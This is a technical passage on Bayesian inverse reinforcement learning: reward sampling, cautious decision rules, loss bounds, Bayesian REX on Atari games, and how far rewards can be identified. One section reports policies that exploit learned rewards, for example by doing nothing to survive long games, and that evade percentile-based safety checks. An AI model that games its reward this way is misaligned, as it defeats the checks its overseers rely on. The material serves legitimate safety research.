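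Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulators for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. A program answered 1,000 questions without error or 2,000 with noise. To score a learned reward, they ranked 500 real trajectories by it and by the true reward and computed the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for perfect agreement. The main alternative was to give a language model a detailed description of the true reward and ask it to write a reward function. These are averages over three runs:

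| True reward | EARS, 2,000 noisy answers | Language model with detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second reward | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Insulin, first reward | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Insulin, second reward | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Traffic, second reward | 0.90 | 1.00 |

EARS did much better where the written description failed and somewhat worse where the description succeeded. When a language model also answered the questions from the same description, the correlations for insulin were 0.84 and 0.95. EARS therefore made better use of the description by using it to answer many small questions than the other method did by turning it directly into a reward function, but it needed far more calls to the model.

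The simulated answers may have inflated EARS's results. The true rewards apply to real trajectories, so the researchers had to fit a substitute that could evaluate imagined ones. They fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they later used to score EARS, so some information about the test could have reached EARS through the answers. Testing on a separate set of trajectories would show whether this affected the results.

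The results depended heavily on the choice of features. When EARS's questions were about the simulator's raw measurements, the insulin correlations fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. The raw data included many quantities that no objective depended on, and the program kept choosing questions about these because its models differed most on them.

Anyone implementing the method should check two printed formulas. The limit in the linear program is printed as ε but should be −ε, so the program allows a reward to slightly favour A after the person has chosen B. The formula for fitting noisy answers has the two labels swapped.

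Two thousand questions would also be a lot for one person to answer, taking more than five and a half hours at ten seconds each. No people took part in the experiments, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether stakeholders could judge trajectories that may be physically impossible.

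## Bounds and cautious decisions from reward samples

A sampler leaves the robot with thousands of possible reward functions, but the robot can follow only one policy. In the earlier example of the cup with a lid, rushing causes a spill with probability 0.1. Suppose the observer has seen the person go carefully once, with no lid on the cup, uses the strict likelihood, and gives both weights a uniform prior between −10 and 0. Rushing is then better under about 56 per cent of the sampled rewards. Choosing the policy that is better under most samples ignores how much the person would lose under each reward, so the robot needs a rule that also weighs those losses.

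### Expected value needs only the average reward

Let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of π as w·μ(π). The totals depend on the policy and the environment but not on w, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[w·μ(π)] = E[w]·μ(π).

A policy's value is linear in the rewards of the individual states, so the policy with the highest expected value is the best policy for the average reward, with or without features. The robot can therefore average its samples and solve the decision process once. This fails if the robot will learn more about the reward while acting, for example by asking a question halfway through, because its later actions then depend on the reward weights w.

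For the lidded cup, the average weights are (−0.83, −6.67). Under these weights, going carefully is worth −1.58 and rushing is worth −1.51, so the robot should rush, though the difference is small.

The average also depends on the scale of each sampled reward. Suppose the robot has only two samples, (−1, −10) and (−1, −5). Rushing loses 0.09 under the first and gains 0.36 under the second, so rushing is better on average. If the second sample were (−0.2, −1) instead, the gain would shrink to 0.07 and the robot should go carefully. A perfectly optimal person would behave identically under (−1, −5) and (−0.2, −1), so the decision here depends on a scale that the robot can't infer from such behaviour.

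### How the average can accept a rare disaster

Suppose the robot can save time by crossing a rug with muddy wheels. Under one reward, with probability 0.95, the person doesn't mind and the shortcut is worth 1. Under the other, with probability 0.05, the rug is an heirloom and crossing it is worth −10. Going round is worth 0 either way. The average value of crossing is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so the robot crosses.

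If ruining the rug had a reward of −20, the average would be −0.05 and the robot would go round. The rule takes severity into account, but only within the range of the samples, and a prior that stops at −10 excludes rewards that make the damage a hundred times worse.

Repetition makes this kind of risk worse. Over many trips with the cup, the spill rate will settle near its average, but the person's feelings about the rug don't vary from trip to trip. A hundred crossings are therefore worth either 100 or −1,000 unless someone stops the robot.

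### Planning for the worst admissible reward

Huang and colleagues avoid probabilities altogether and choose the policy whose lowest value over the admissible set is as high as possible:

max over π, min over admissible w, of w·μ(π).

In their two-route example, the top route earns 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. If both rewards are admissible, this rule selects the bottom route. But if the first reward has a probability of 90 per cent, the top route earns 97 on average, so guaranteeing 90 means earning 7 less on average.

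The problem is a game between an agent who picks a policy and an adversary who picks a reward. Huang and colleagues prove that the game can be solved exactly in polynomial time, but they warn that the method is slow in practice and give a simpler one. In each round, the program finds the best policy for the sum of the adversary's past rewards, and the admissible reward that is worst for the agent's past policies. It adds a little random noise to both calculations. After T rounds, the agent picks one of its T policies at random and follows it. The bound on how far this falls short of the best possible worst case shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

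In one experiment, an expert demonstrated on a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that also contained a fifth. The agent avoided the fifth terrain entirely and otherwise favoured the same terrains as the expert. In another, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart with a blue block on one side and a yellow block on the other. After learning from an expert who had seen only the blue block and kept away from it, the agent avoided both. When a second expert showed that the yellow block was harmless, the agent moved further in that direction, into useful space it had avoided because no demonstration had shown it to be safe.

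Worst-case value can also be a poor guide when every policy has a low value under some reward. A third reward in the example might give the top route 10 and the bottom route 9. These would become the worst-case values, so the rule would select the top route, gaining 1 under the third reward but risking a loss of 20 under the second. Minimising the largest loss relative to the best policy would still select the bottom route.

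Worst-case planning also doesn't always favour behaviour that looks gentle. With the lidded cup, the worst admissible weights for both actions are (−2.5, −10). Under these weights, going carefully is worth −4.75 and rushing is worth about −3.63, so the robot should rush.

Samples are also a bad way to find the worst case. Suppose ten weights are uniform between −1 and 1 and a policy's total for every feature is 1. Its worst value is −10, but the lowest value among 10,000 independent draws will be around −6.4, because very little of the set's volume is near its corners. Solving a linear program gives the true worst case for a fixed policy on a polytope.

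### Planning on the bad tail

A compromise is to judge a policy by its results under the worst few per cent of the sampled rewards. The 95 per cent value at risk is the smallest number that the loss does not exceed with probability at least 0.95. In the rug example, it is 0 for crossing, because the loss is zero with probability exactly 0.95. The 96 per cent value at risk is 10. Value at risk is a quantile, so it doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are.

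Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the tail. For crossing the rug, the average value in the worst 5 per cent of cases is −10. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) combines this with expected value and maximises

λ × (expected value) + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

The user sets λ between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the posterior-mean rule and smaller values give more caution. At the 5 per cent tail, the robot crosses the rug only if λ is above 0.957.

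When the states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities known, a linear program can solve this problem. Let vᵢ be the policy's value under sample i. The CVaR of N samples at the 5 per cent tail is

max over t of t − (1/(0.05N)) Σ max(0, t − vᵢ).

Each vᵢ is linear in the policy's feature totals, so adding a shortfall variable for each sample makes the problem linear. The paper reports better overall performance than earlier methods that considered only the worst case or only the average. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous problems with unknown dynamics by improving the policy in small steps along the gradient of the same objective.

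A sample describes the tail of the posterior least well. With 1,000 draws, a 5 per cent CVaR depends on only the worst 50, and the effective number is smaller if the draws are correlated. The CVaR estimate can therefore be much noisier than an estimate of the mean.

### Bounding a policy's loss

Brown and Niekum use the samples to judge a policy that someone has already chosen. For each sampled reward Rᵢ, they compute the policy's loss relative to the best policy for that reward:

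Zᵢ = V*(Rᵢ) − V^π(Rᵢ).

The absolute values of the reward weights must sum to one, because without a fixed scale the loss could be any size. The losses are then sorted to find one that is probably above the true 95th percentile, q.

With independent draws, each loss falls below q with probability 0.95, so all N losses fall below it with probability 0.95ᴺ. This is 0.051 for 58 draws and 0.0485 for 59. With 59 draws, therefore, the largest loss is an upper bound on q with at least 95 per cent confidence. With more draws, a smaller loss will do. The k-th smallest loss is at least q unless k or more draws fall below q, so for a quantile level α

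P(k-th smallest loss ≥ q) = Σ C(N, i) αⁱ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of N. The program uses the smallest k for which this sum reaches 0.95.

For the lidded cup, the exact 95th percentile of the loss on the original scale is 0.60 if the robot rushes and 0.79 if it goes carefully. The largest of 59 losses from rushing would typically be about 0.75. With 1,000 draws, k is 962, and the bound falls to about 0.63. A larger sample tightens the bound but doesn't change the uncertainty about the person.

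The quantile level, α, concerns the posterior, 5 per cent of which may involve losses greater than q, whereas the confidence level concerns only the error from using a finite number of draws.

Brown and Niekum's printed sum runs from 1 to k instead of from 0 to k − 1, and their normal approximation has the same shift. With 30 draws, their formula gives the largest loss as a 95 per cent confidence bound, but the true confidence is 79 per cent. The shift makes little difference with the 495 draws in their grid experiments, where the true confidence is about 94 per cent. The exact sum is easy to compute and avoids the problem.

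Draws from a chain are correlated, so the chain must run long enough to give an effective sample size of 59, not just for 59 steps. Brown and Niekum obtained their 495 draws from 10,000 steps by discarding the first 100 and keeping every twentieth step after that. These draws may still be correlated, which would make the true confidence lower than the formula gives.

### Tests on grids and a highway

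Brown and Niekum first tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight terrain features. They compared the bound on the 95th percentile with the true loss of a policy from an existing IRL method. The bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, and it held in 98 per cent of cases. The true weights came from the same uniform distribution that the sampler used as its prior, which favours their method.

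An earlier theoretical bound by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire was too high by about 143, 64 and 48. No policy can lose more than 10 with these features, weights and discount factor, so those bounds were uninformative. Brown and Niekum calculate that the theoretical bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match their own bound after one demonstration.

In another test, the demonstrator took a random action 20 per cent of the time. When the sampler assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator, with β = 50, the bound was often below the true loss. With β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds nearly always held and were tighter than a worst-case bound based on feature totals.

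The worst-case bound is the largest difference between the demonstrator's and the policy's totals for any single feature. It is easy to compute but can rank policies badly, as it did in a simulated highway experiment. The demonstration was a single 100-step drive that avoided collisions and changed lanes at random.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from samples | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
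| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores cars, changes lanes at random | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The sample-based bound ranked the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranked the safe driver last because that driver's lane totals differed most from the demonstrator's, and the bound has to hold even if the demonstrator cares only about lanes. The sampled rewards had to explain the demonstrator's individual choices, including steering away from other cars.

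Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. Their program repeatedly changed the action in whichever state most reduced the 99th percentile of the loss, and stopped when no single change helped. On a grid where one demonstration had shown that red squares were worse than white ones but not how much worse, the resulting policy took a longer route to avoid the red squares. The search can miss improvements that require changing the actions in several states at once.

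### Asking for help where the loss could be large

A robot can use the same calculation to decide where it needs another demonstration. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the robot finds the best policy for the most probable reward. For every starting state, it computes that policy's loss under each sampled reward and takes the 95th percentile. It asks the person what to do in the state where this percentile loss is highest, runs the sampler again with the answer, and stops once the highest percentile loss is below a chosen limit.

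An older method queries the state where the best action varies most across the samples. It differs from the risk-aware method when this variation has little effect on the total reward. In the paper's example, a robot that starts near the right-hand edge of a grid has to cross a blue square whatever it does. The older method uses its second query on a state beside a blue square, while the risk-aware method queries a yellow square that the robot could avoid.

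On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, the risk-aware method reduced the loss faster than the older method. When the robot instead showed a short run and the person marked its good and bad parts, a method based on information gain needed fewer runs but took about 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method. Choosing at random took 0.0015 seconds, so these times probably exclude the sampler, which has to run again after every answer.

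Risk-aware questions had a small advantage over random ones on grids where almost any state was informative. But on a grid with a barrier and few informative states, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01. Risk-aware questions also led to smaller errors than random ones in simulations of a robot learning where to place a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table.

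Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the value of the best policy, so that the stopping limit can be a percentage, which is easier to choose. This works only if the best value is positive. In the original kitchen, with no lid and weights of (−1, −10), going carefully is worth −1.9 and rushing −2.98, so the loss from rushing is 1.08, or −57 per cent of the best value. That is below any positive limit, so a robot that planned to rush would stop asking.

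### Sampling only the last layer of a network

Finding the best policy for a single reward in a video game can take hours, so neither PolicyWalk nor the loss bound is practical there. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid planning by learning from ranked demonstrations. Their two-stage method, Bayesian REX, applies the logistic answer model to every pair of demonstrations.

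1. Train a neural network to compress the last four frames of the game into 64 numbers, φ(s). Several tasks shape these features at once: reconstructing the frames, predicting the next features, identifying the action taken between two states, estimating the time between them, and predicting which of two demonstrations ranks higher.
2. Freeze the network, so that the reward is w·φ(s), and sample only the 64 weights in w with Metropolis-Hastings steps.

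Each step takes little computation because φ is frozen. The return of a demonstration is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of φ(s) over its frames, so the program can compute Φ once and store it. With 12 demonstrations, testing a proposed w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications plus the logistic terms for 66 pairs. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes without using its graphics processor. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample in standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor.

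Successive samples from the chain are correlated, so they explore less of the posterior than the same number of independent draws would. In most games, each proposal adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight and rescales the weight vector to length 1. If the posterior covered the whole sphere of such vectors, the 195,000 steps kept after burn-in would contain only about 77 effective draws of a predicted return, even if the sampler accepted every proposal. The chain would cross a more concentrated posterior in fewer steps. The paper lists rapid mixing among the assumptions behind its bounds.

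Brown and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games. The 12 demonstrations came from partly trained players, and the true game scores supplied the rankings, so there were no ranking errors. A learning program then trained on the average sampled reward or on the most probable one. The comparison method, T-REX, fits a single reward network to the same rankings. Scores are averages over 30 games:

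| Game | Best demonstration | Average reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both versions beat the best demonstration in every game. The average reward was much better than the most probable one in Enduro and never much worse, which supports the posterior-mean rule. (Two tables in the paper's appendix swap the labels of these columns, but separate evaluations of the same policies match the labels used here.)

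On small grids, where standard Bayesian IRL is practical, the better method depended on the data. With 30 optimal demonstrations, standard Bayesian IRL had a loss of 0.006 and Bayesian REX 0.034. With 20 ranked demonstrations of random behaviour, standard Bayesian IRL had a loss of 3.078 and Bayesian REX 0.006, because standard Bayesian IRL treated the random behaviour as an attempt to earn high reward.

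### Catching policies that exploit the learned reward

To evaluate a policy, Bayesian REX estimates the policy's feature totals from 100 games and takes their dot product with each sampled weight vector w. This gives a distribution of predicted returns, and the 5th percentile serves as a cautious estimate. Unlike Brown and Niekum's earlier bound, this percentile bounds the policy's value rather than its loss, and it does not correct for the finite number of reward samples.

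Longer games tended to have higher scores in the demonstrations, so the learned rewards often favoured survival. Brown and colleagues tested this with a policy that does nothing. In some games, it can survive until the emulator stops without scoring a point. They compared it with players at several stages of training, of which policy D was the most advanced:

| Game | Policy D, average | Policy D, 5th percentile | Doing nothing, average | Doing nothing, 5th percentile |
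|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 31.5 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 25.3 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

Doing nothing has a higher average predicted return than policy D in all three games, but a lower 5th-percentile return in Beam Rider and Breakout. The sampled reward functions assign different rewards to doing nothing, a type of behaviour that no demonstration contained, and small differences per frame add up to large differences in return over a very long game.

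In Seaquest, both figures favour doing nothing. Doing nothing and policy D both have an average predicted reward of about 0.025 per frame, but the idle game lasts 44 times as long. Almost all the samples reward survival, so a low percentile can't reveal the mistake. One of the method's priors may contribute to this, because it requires the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return, which favours rewards that are positive in most frames. When Brown and colleagues added a single idle game at the bottom of the ranking and ran the sampler again, the average prediction for doing nothing fell to −321.7.

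A cautious choice can also rule out good policies. In Breakout, the policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, compared with 41 for policy D. Yet the higher-scoring policy had the lowest 5th percentile of the policies tested, −370.2, because no demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks and the sampled rewards assigned different values to hitting them. After Brown and colleagues added one of this policy's games at the top of the ranking and an idle game at the bottom, its 5th percentile rose to 289.1. A low percentile therefore identifies unfamiliar behaviour, and a person still has to judge whether it is good.

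In a different Beam Rider test, the worse policy had the higher bound, which is a more worrying error. Over the first 2,000 frames, a policy trained on the true score earned 2,135 points and had a 5th percentile of 19.5, while one trained on the Bayesian REX reward earned 649 points and had a 5th percentile of 38.1. The second policy had learned whatever behaviour the sampled rewards favoured, even where they shared a mistake. A bound is less trustworthy for a policy optimised against the same samples.

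### What freezing the features leaves out

If two screens have the same features φ(s), every sampled reward w·φ(s) is equal for both, so the samples show no uncertainty about the difference between their rewards. If the network has failed to encode whether an enemy is about to fire, no sampled reward can depend on it, and a policy that ignores the danger may have a narrow range of predicted returns. Brown and colleagues assume good features and leave detecting missing relevant ones to future work.

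The method also uses the rankings twice, first to help train the features and then as evidence about the weights, as if the features had been fixed in advance. Another network trained on the same 12 demonstrations might produce different features and predictions, but the posterior does not account for this. Repeating the whole procedure with several networks would show how much this matters and would still take far less time than standard Bayesian IRL.

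### When the whole network is uncertain

Modern reward models for language systems usually have millions or billions of weights. Running long Markov chains over all of them is rarely practical, so researchers usually approximate the posterior.

One option is a variational approximation, as in AVRIL and QVIRL. From a simple family, it picks the distribution q(θ) over the unknown quantities θ that maximises

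E_q[log P(answers | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term favours a good fit to the answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior, which penalises unnecessary certainty. Results depend heavily on the chosen family. In the 2026 tests by Bajgar and colleagues, QVIRL's intervals contained the true reward about as often as they should, while AVRIL's contained it far less often.

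The unknown quantity can also be the user's tastes instead of the network's weights. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives each user a short hidden vector z that represents their tastes. An encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and returns a distribution over z, and the reward model takes z as an extra input. If half the users prefer detailed answers and half prefer short ones, a standard reward model scores the two about equally, while this one can infer which kind a given user prefers. Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10 to 25 per cent over existing methods in predicting rewards on language tasks. The encoder and the reward network each have a single fitted set of weights, so the spread of z describes uncertainty about the user's tastes but not about the network itself.

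They also found that different values of z gave rewards on very different scales, which made training harder. They therefore replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data. All rewards then lie between 0 and 1, so no user type dominates an average just because its rewards are on a larger scale. But this removes information that a cautious agent needs, because an outcome that loses nearly every comparison scores close to 0 whether it is slightly worse than the rest or catastrophic.

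The Laplace approximation takes an ordinary trained network and replaces the posterior over its weights with a Gaussian. The mean is θ̂, the most probable set of weights, and the covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-posterior at θ̂. For a single weight with a prior variance of 1, the prior contributes 1 to the curvature and 50 comparisons contribute 0.2 each, which gives a total of 11 and a standard deviation of 1/√11 ≈ 0.30. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so programs keep only parts of it, such as the block for the last layer. Like Bayesian REX, the last-layer version omits uncertainty about the features.

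A Gaussian around one peak also misses any other peaks. For the person who turned left towards a bakery and a café, the approximation would describe either someone who likes the bakery or someone who likes the café, depending on where training ended. It can't approximate the uniform distribution on a polytope, because the density has zero curvature inside the polytope.

An ensemble is simpler to build. The researcher trains several networks from different random starting points, often on different parts of the data, and treats their predictions as samples. Small ensembles are poorly suited to bounds, since the lowest of five independent draws falls below the 5th percentile only 23 per cent of the time. The networks can also make the same mistakes because they share data and design, and their predictions are not guaranteed to follow the posterior distribution.

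Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five T-REX networks. In Beam Rider, the ensemble gave policy D a lower 5th percentile (−304) than the weakest player (−120), although policy D scored nearly six times as many points. But the ensemble was better at detecting idleness. It gave doing nothing the lowest average prediction in all five games, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed. In Seaquest, however, the ensemble ranked the weakest active player above the better ones, and a policy trained on its reward scored zero.

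They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and treats the predictions as samples. With 50 random patterns, the 5th percentile of predicted return for a policy that does nothing was low in Beam Rider and Space Invaders but high in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. The spread of these samples also doesn't necessarily shrink with more data, as a posterior's normally would. Yet in Beam Rider, the policy trained on the dropout reward scored 7,243, more than any policy from Bayesian REX, so a high score doesn't show that a method's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

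## What the spread of the samples does not measure

Under one of the priors used earlier, there is a 56 per cent chance that the person would rush once the cup has a lid. An estimate of that figure from a thousand independent draws has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which falls to 0.16 with 100,000 draws. Longer runs reduce only this sampling error. They don't help distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour, make the prior less arbitrary, or correct a wrong model of how the person chooses.

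### Different rewards, same behaviour

Multiplying a reward by a positive number, as noted earlier, leaves the best actions unchanged. Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change with the same effect. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the step into a state adds its discounted potential and the next step subtracts the same amount, leaving only −Φ(s₀) for the starting state s₀. Q*(s, a) therefore becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) for every action a, and the best action doesn't change. A softmax demonstrator's choices don't change either, because they depend only on differences between Q-values. Scaling does affect a softmax demonstrator, since doubling every reward makes errors rarer. An observer who fixes β can therefore estimate the scale of the rewards, but the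 estimate depends on that β being correct.

Suppose a person with weights (−1, −3) rushes with the unlidded cup. A step spent at a spill costs them 4. Now give the spill a potential of −4 and every other state a potential of zero, with γ = 0.9. The shaped reward takes away 3.6 at the moment the cup spills and nothing while the robot mops up, so it describes someone who minds the accident and not the puddle. Another reward charges 0.72, the average of that loss, for every rush, whether or not anything spills. It describes someone who dislikes rushing itself. Under all three rewards, going carefully is worth −1.90 and rushing −1.72. Changing the kitchen or the discount factor separates them:

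| What the person minds | Original kitchen | Spill chance raised to 0.3 | Discount factor lowered to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puddle | Rush | Careful | Rush |
| The accident | Rush | Careful | Careful |
| Rushing itself | Rush | Rush | Careful |

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these examples cover every case. Two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, shaping, and moving reward between possible next states without changing its average. A new spill probability changes that average, so it separates the person who dislikes rushing from the other two. Only a different discount factor can separate the puddle from the accident, because shaping preserves the ranking of policies under any transition probabilities.

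The robot's two feature weights can describe only the person who minds the puddle, so no sample of those weights represents the other two people, however widely the samples spread.

A more flexible reward has the opposite problem. On a 16 × 16 grid with five actions, giving each state and action its own reward creates 1,280 unknowns. Lazzati and Metelli show that the rewards consistent with a softmax demonstrator's exact policy π are

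R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′) + (1/β) log(π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s)),

where the values V(s) can be anything. So 256 unknowns remain free, one for each square. The likelihood is constant in those directions, and the spread of the samples there reflects the prior, however many demonstrations the observer collects. Much of that spread is harmless in the original environment because it doesn't alter behaviour.

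### Searching for several distinct rewards

Balakrishnan and colleagues use shaping to avoid testing the same solution twice. Their method, BO-IRL, searches for rewards that make the demonstrations probable. Testing a reward requires solving the decision process, so BO-IRL is designed to test as few as possible. It fits a Gaussian process, a probability model for an unknown function, to the likelihoods found so far, then tests the reward with the largest expected improvement over the best likelihood.

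A standard Gaussian process assumes that rewards with similar parameters have similar likelihoods. That works badly here, because shaping can change the parameters greatly without changing the behaviour. BO-IRL instead compares rewards by

ρ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / (exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))),

where R(τ) is the total discounted reward along the demonstration τ, and the sum runs over random trajectories τ′ with the same starting state and length. On long trajectories, shaping adds nearly the same amount to every total, and this cancels in the fraction. Shaped versions of a reward therefore end up at the same point, and the program can spend its tests elsewhere.

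On a road network from the Swedish town of Borlänge, with simulated drivers, the method found bands of good solutions. Any reward that traded travel time against left turns in the right proportion explained the routes. The method matched the expert's average reward in every run, after 2 tests on average, while Ramachandran and Amir's sampler did so in 80 per cent of runs and took 98 iterations. On a small grid, the sampler succeeded in 80 per cent of runs and took about 630 iterations, while the method succeeded in 70 per cent and took 16.

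Balakrishnan and colleagues also report that the sampler concentrated near the true reward and missed other regions that were equally probable. If those regions were equally probable under the sampler's own likelihood, a converged chain with a uniform prior would have visited them. This part of the difference therefore looks like sampling error, which a longer run would reduce.

Finding more solutions doesn't show which one is right. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, BO-IRL's success rate fell in later iterations. An early solution rewarded the arm only for getting close to the target, which was the purpose of the task. A later one fitted the demonstrations better but gave the same reward anywhere inside a large sphere. The spread of the Gaussian process measures uncertainty about the likelihoods of untested rewards, not about what the demonstrator wants, so it couldn't have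 been used to detect this problem.

### One set of answers, several uniform priors

Whether a prior looks neutral depends on the units. In the pans and shirts example, the person's answers implied w₂ ≤ w₁ ≤ 2w₂, with both weights between 0 and 1. The probability that a clean pan is worth more than 1.5 ironed shirts is 1/3 if the weights are uniform over the triangle that the two-weight sampler explored, and 1/2 if the ratio w₁/w₂ is uniform between 1 and 2.

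The two priors differ because the triangle gives w₂/w₁ a uniform distribution, but not w₁/w₂. An observer gets 1/3 with a uniform prior on the number of pans per shirt, and 1/2 with a uniform prior on the number of shirts per pan. A uniform prior on the logarithm of the ratio gives about 0.42, whichever item comes first. The person has said nothing that favours any of these figures.

More answers can make the choice of prior matter less. If further questions narrow w₁/w₂ to between 1.45 and 1.55, the first two priors give probabilities of 48 and 50 per cent. But more answers help only with quantities they constrain. The probability of rushing with the lidded cup depended heavily on whether the prior allowed positive weights, and under the strict likelihood no number of careful trips with the old cup would change that.

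The junction with a bakery and a café on the left and a bank on the right illustrates Lazzati and Metelli's objection that a uniform prior over a box of rewards favours some policies from the start. If we ignore discounting and the three rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, turning left is best unless the bank has the highest reward, so its prior probability of being best is 2/3. The two policies that turn left each have a prior probability of 1/3 of being best, while the two that turn right each have 1/6. The policies that turn right differ only in what the person would have done on the left.

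### Averaging the feasible set in closed form

Lazzati and Metelli's answer to this bias is a reference distribution that gives every deterministic policy the same probability. They assign a separate reward to each state and action and describe it through values and advantages. An action's advantage, A(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. Any reward that makes a given policy optimal has exactly one description of the form

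R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′) + A(s, a),

with A equal to zero for the policy's own actions and at most zero for the others. Lazzati and Metelli put limits on V and A instead of on R and make the distribution uniform over the rewards within those limits. Turning values and advantages into rewards stretches the volume by a factor that depends on the policy, so they adjust the limit on V to cancel the stretching.

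The average reward, or centroid, then needs no sampler. The limits on V are symmetric about zero, so V averages to zero and disappears. If advantages can go down to −C, the advantage of each action that the person rejected averages −C/2. After rescaling, the centroid is 1 for the person's action and 0 for every other action in the states they visit. In a state they never visit, it is 1 divided by the number of actions. For a softmax demonstrator who can reach every state, the same argument gives

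R(s, a) = log(π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s)).

The program can estimate these centroids by counting. If an optimal person's route covers 100 states, and each state appears in at least a tenth of the trajectories, about 76 trajectories are enough to find the exact centroid with probability 0.95.

If a person goes carefully 75 per cent of the time, the centroid reward is 0 for going carefully and −1.10 for rushing. A robot using this reward would go carefully no matter how safe the lid made rushing, because the penalty is for rushing itself. The average of the sampled weights in the previous section led to the opposite decision. Both methods average over rewards that fit careful behaviour, but they assume different kinds of reward and different distributions over them.

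Lazzati and Metelli's simulations showed the same tendency to repeat actions. They planned with the centroids on a 10 × 10 grid where the directions of the arrow actions were reversed. The resulting policies resembled one chosen to match the expert's original states and actions as closely as possible. The simulations show how the method generalises but don't measure how much a real person would lose by it. Lazzati and Metelli also mention earlier work that considered the logarithm of the policy as a reward and found that it could fail in new environments.

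Lazzati and Metelli's distribution is neutral between policies only in the environment where the expert acted, and even there it depends on how the observer divides up the actions. If the robot has one careful route and one hurried one, each gets a probability of one half. Adding a second careful route that differs only in which side of a chair it passes would raise the probability of taking a careful route to two thirds. Lazzati and Metelli don't claim that people's rewards follow the distribution. They use it to choose a policy when nothing else is known, and so far only in problems with a small number of states.

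### Preferences or mistakes

The third problem is that people don't choose as the likelihood assumes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour. Someone who always takes the cup carefully might dislike spills and plan well, love spills and plan as badly as possible, or have no preferences and act from habit.

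Any reward can explain any behaviour in this way, because some planner always produces that behaviour from that reward. When the planner is known, watching the person in more environments removes some of the ambiguity between rewards. It may not help here, because the observer can be wrong about the planner in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the robot follows, some reward in the allowed range would make the robot's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

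A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward, and argue as follows.

1. A planner and a reward together determine the behaviour, so a program that produces them needs only a short addition to produce the behaviour too. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
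2. A few extra instructions turn the behaviour into a useless explanation, such as a planner that always acts this way combined with a reward of zero. Such explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions. Simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.
4. A realistic explanation has to be longer, because it must record the details of human error. One example is the size of the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

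The last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence from psychology. The other steps depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation happened to be the shortest. They therefore restrict the argument to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems reasonable.

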